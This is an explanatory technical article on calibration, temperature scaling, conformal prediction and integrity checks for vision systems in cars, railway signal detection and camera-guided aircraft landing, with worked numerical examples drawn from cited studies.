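A threshold only needs scores that are higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Other software may use the score as a probability, for example to weigh the camera's answer against the radar's, and then the scores must also be calibrated. A classifier is calibrated if, for every confidence level c,

P(answer is right | confidence = c) = c

Few answers have exactly the same score, so engineers sort them into bins of similar confidence. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

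ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n the total. Here is an example with 1,000 answers in three bins.

| Confidence scores | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 200 | 50% | 60% | 10 points | 2 points |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 300 | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 3 points |
| Above 0.9 | 500 | 96% | 90% | 6 points | 3 points |

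The expected calibration error is 8%. The classifier is underconfident in the first row and overconfident in the other two. If all the answers were in a single bin, the average confidence would be 82% and the accuracy 78%. The calibration error would then drop to 4%, because the underconfidence and overconfidence would partly cancel.

A limit on this error therefore has to specify both the bins and the size of the test set. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that the measure is sensitive to small test sets. Suppose engineers test a perfectly calibrated classifier, whose scores are all close to 80%, on 300 images split into 15 bins of 20. Chance alone would produce an average calibration error of about 7%.

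For object detectors, it is less clear what the score should match. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that YOLO detectors are trained to output the probability of an object multiplied by the overlap between the predicted box and the true one. A score of 50% could come from a perfectly placed box with a 50% chance of containing an object, or from a box that certainly contains an object but has only 50% overlap with the true box. A carmaker that wants calibrated scores must say which of the two quantities the scores should describe.

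### Calibrated and useless

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weather forecaster who predicts the same chance of rain every day. If that chance equals the share of days that are rainy, the forecasts are calibrated, but they don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

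A classifier can have zero calibration error and still miss every pedestrian. If 100 of 1,000 images contain a pedestrian, a classifier that answers "no pedestrian" to every image with 90% confidence is right 90% of the time. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but it is wrong on all 100 images that contain a pedestrian.

Another classifier reports a pedestrian in 100 images with 90% confidence and is right in 90 of them. For the other 900, it answers "no pedestrian" with 98.9% confidence and is right in 890. Its calibration error is also zero, but its scores distinguish more reliable answers from less reliable ones. A threshold of 0.95 accepts only the "no pedestrian" answers, which gives a remaining error rate of 1% and a remaining accuracy rate of 89% over all 1,000 images. The constant classifier gives every answer the same confidence, so a threshold accepts either all of its answers,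 with an error rate of 10%, or none.

The Brier score also distinguishes the two classifiers. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a pedestrian and 0 for none. Lower scores are better, and the constant classifier scores 0.09 while the useful one scores about 0.019. Calibration should therefore be one of several requirements, including limits on errors.

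### Dividing by a temperature

Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that the neural networks of the time were systematically overconfident. Their paper, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, is the usual reference for temperature scaling, a correction that engineers apply after training. A network first produces a raw number z for each category, and softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides them all by a constant T beforehand:

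pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose the raw numbers for "stop", "give way" and "no entry" are 4, 2 and 0.

| Temperature | Stop | Give way | No entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 1 (no correction) | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |

A temperature above 1 corrects overconfidence, and one below 1 corrects underconfidence. Engineers choose the temperature that gives the correct answers the highest overall probability on a set of labelled images not used for training. Changing the temperature doesn't change how the classifier ranks the categories, so its answers and errors stay the same.

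Temperature scaling does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. With two categories, it changes the confidence scores but not how the images rank by confidence. Each remaining error rate therefore still comes with the same remaining accuracy rate, at a different threshold.

### Newer networks and unfamiliar images

Image classifiers are no longer generally overconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested six networks on ImageNet photographs. The three newer networks, all published before 2025, were more accurate than the older ones, but their confidence scores were too low for their accuracy. The table compares an older network, Vision Transformer, with a newer one, ConvNeXt.

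| Network | Accuracy | Calibration error | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer | 81.8% | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| ConvNeXt | 86.2% | 9.4% | 1.6% |

If ConvNeXt was underconfident at every level, its average confidence was only about 77%. Underconfidence is safer than overconfidence, but it makes a system with a fixed confidence threshold discard correct answers.

They then tested the networks on photographs with added blur, fog, noise and other faults. The older networks became more overconfident as the images got worse. The newer networks started out underconfident, so their calibration error fell as the faults lowered their accuracy towards their confidence scores.

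Temperature scaling can undo this. Engineers correct underconfidence by raising all the scores, and the scores stay raised when fog makes the answers worse. For EVA, another of the newer networks, temperature scaling increased the calibration error by 1.8 percentage points at the second-highest level of damage and by 3.4 points at the highest. If a requirement covers calibration only in clear weather, a classifier could meet it with a correction that makes its calibration worse in fog.

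The favourable pattern did not hold for medical images. Hekler and colleagues retrained four of the networks on ultrasound images, X-rays, skin photographs and retinal scans. When they damaged the skin photographs, calibration worsened along with accuracy, even for the newer networks. They attribute the good results on ImageNet to extensive earlier training on similar photographs.

Roschewitz and colleagues studied changes that occur in practice, such as a new mammography scanner or retinal images from another country. They trained 420 classifiers for eight tasks. Those that started from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a huge collection of images, were consistently better calibrated on the changed images than those trained from scratch. Averaging the answers of three classifiers improved calibration further, most of all when temperature scaling was applied to each classifier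 first.

The team added pictures of textures, unrelated to the task, to the images used for setting the temperature. Texture pictures equal in number to about 10% of those images were usually enough. Adding them improved single classifiers' calibration on changed images but often worsened it on familiar ones, and it did not help the averaged classifiers.

*Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports results for a model that links images with text, used without further training on the categories. Over ten image collections, its accuracy averages 74.3% and its calibration error averages 4.4%, but the calibration error ranges from 1.6% to 9.1% between collections. A buyer can't infer a pedestrian detector's calibration from such an average and has to measure it on images from the roads where the detector will be used, in each kind of weather.

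### A list of answers instead of one

With conformal prediction, the system returns a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one at least a chosen share of the time, however bad the network's scores are. Engineers need only a calibration set of labelled images that the network has not trained on. Suppose they have nine such images of traffic signs and want the set of answers to contain the right one at least 80% of the time.

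1. For each image, they calculate how badly the network did: 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct sign. Sorted, the nine results are 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.90.
2. They multiply the number of images plus one by the required share, 10 × 0.8 = 8, rounding up if necessary.
3. They take the eighth value in the sorted list, 0.65, as the limit.
4. For each new image, the system returns every sign for which 1 minus the probability is at most 0.65. These are the signs with a probability of at least 0.35.

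If the network gives a new image 93% for "stop", the set contains only "stop". If it gives 50% for "stop", 40% for "give way" and 10% for "no entry", the set contains "stop" and "give way", and the car could slow down because both signs require caution.

The guarantee follows from ranking the new image's value together with those of the nine others. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, its value is equally likely to take any of the ten places. It therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the set contains the correct sign.

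The condition is that the images are exchangeable, meaning every order of the old and new images is equally likely. Independent images from the same roads and weather meet this condition, but consecutive video frames and images from a new country don't.

Stricter guarantees need more calibration images. A 99% guarantee needs at least 99, because with fewer, the required place is beyond the end of the list and the prediction set has to include every possible sign. A 99.9999% guarantee needs at least 999,999.

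A poor network still meets the guarantee, but its sets are large. The method can also return an empty set, for example if three signs have a probability of about 33% each. Bloomfield and colleagues stress that the guaranteed probability describes the procedure, not any single answer. For example, an empty set is certain to be wrong, while a set containing every sign is certain to be right.

### Boxes around railway signals

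Drivers on secondary railway lines in France have to read signals beside the track, and software that recognises the signals could help. In *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals*, Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023) applied the method to the boxes that a detector draws around the signals. They took 1,395 images from videos of 25 lines, at least three seconds apart so that neighbouring images would be less alike. They wanted the box to contain the whole signal in 90% of cases.

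For each signal the detector found in the 700 calibration images, the researchers measured how far each side of the true box lay outside the predicted one. They then calculated a margin for each side that would be too small in at most 2.5% of cases, so the risk that at least one of the four margins is too small is at most 10%.

| Boxes | Detected signals entirely inside the box |
|---|---|
| As predicted | 10.6% |
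| Widened by a fixed number of pixels | 92.1% |
| Widened in proportion to their size | 89.4% |

The second kind of margin added 22% of the box's width on the left, 21% on the right, 37% of its height at the top and 21% at the bottom. A box of 20 by 50 pixels would grow to about 29 by 79, more than twice the area. The result of 89.4% is slightly below the target. This is consistent with the guarantee, which holds on average over many calibration and test sets, not for each one.

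The guarantee covers only the signals that the detector finds. If the detector finds 60 out of 100, the widened boxes will contain about 54 of those 60, and the guarantee doesn't apply to the 40 it missed. The guarantee also covers only a signal's position, not whether the light is red or green.

In a larger study of 3,414 images, *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023) therefore tried a guarantee that applies to whole images and counts missed signals. They widened the boxes until the average share of signals not fully covered was at most 10%, with a small allowance for the limited number of calibration images. The table shows how much the boxes had to grow, by the paper's measure.

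| Detector | Guarantee for detected signals | Guarantee for all signals |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, trained further on railway images | 1.3 times | 13.1 times |
| DETR, trained further on railway images | 1.6 times | 3.4 times |
| DiffusionDet, not trained further | 1.5 times | 3.2 times |

YOLOv5 did best under the guarantee for detected signals, because it reported few signals and placed those boxes accurately, but it did worst when missed signals also counted. Without further training on railway images, YOLOv5 and DETR could not reach the 10%, because adding a margin to the boxes cannot help in an image where the detector has drawn none. A buyer should therefore ask for the guarantee on whole images. The buyer also needs a separate limit on false alarms, because one box around the entire image would cover every signal.

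The guarantee is also an average over conditions. Suppose 90% of the images show daylight and the rest show night, and the boxes contain the signal in 94% of the daylight images but only 54% of the night images. The overall share is still 90%. Engineers could get a guarantee for the night by calibrating with night images alone, but they would need enough images of every condition they want to cover. However many images they use, they cannot get a guarantee for one particular signal. The detector might, for example, misplace a signal half hidden by a tree every time.

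Andéol and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee must be adapted to streams of data before anyone can use it on a moving train, where consecutive images are alike.

### Runway corners that do not fit together

Valentin and colleagues use predicted uncertainty to reject bad estimates when an aircraft lands by camera. Their network estimates the positions of the runway's four corners in the image rather than assigning a class, and other software uses the corners to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation. For each corner, the network also outputs a standard deviation, the predicted typical size of its error, which was usually about one pixel.

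Calibration works much the same way for positions, so a 95% range must contain the true position in 95% of the images. In tests on 1,261 images, the network was well calibrated but slightly overconfident, and Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing each standard deviation by about 20%. If the true errors are 20% larger than predicted, a 95% range contains the true position only about 90% of the time.

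The software checks whether the four corners fit together, with a method that aircraft already use to detect faulty satellite signals. It does not rely on the predicted uncertainty alone, because on unfamiliar images the network can be badly wrong and still predict a small uncertainty. The software finds the aircraft position that best explains the four corners and calculates where the corners should appear from there. It divides each discrepancy by the predicted standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. If the sum S is too large, it rejects the whole estimate.

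Four corners have eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation account for six unknowns, which leaves two surplus measurements for the check. If the predicted uncertainties are right, then

P(S > s) = e^(−s/2)

For false alarms in 1% of images, the limit s is therefore 9.2. If the true errors are 20% larger than predicted, S is on average 1.44 times as large, and the false alarm rate rises to about 4%. Predicted uncertainties that are too large lower the false alarm rate but let more faulty estimates pass. Valentin and colleagues say slight underconfidence is the safer fault because it keeps the check sensitive, which contradicts their own account of how the sum behaves.

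To test the check, the researchers moved the far end of the runway by 184 metres in the network's estimates. The sums for these altered estimates were clearly separate from the normal ones. But this tested only one type of artificial error, which distorts the runway's shape. The check can't detect errors that leave the shape plausible. If the network mistook a parallel runway of the same size for the right one, the corners would fit together perfectly but the calculated position would be wrong.

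An estimate that passes the check can therefore still be far off. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, calculate a bound on the position error that holds with a chosen probability even if the check has missed a faulty point. If the bound exceeds the largest error that is safe for the landing, the system declares itself unavailable and the aircraft relies on other instruments.

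The size of the bound depends on the distance to the runway, the number of points the network locates, the predicted uncertainty of each point, and the list of faults that engineers consider possible. If any combination of points could be wrong by any amount, the bound would be infinite. An overly cautious bound is still safe, but it makes the system unavailable more often than necessary. Bruvik and colleagues demonstrate the method on an illustrative runway example.
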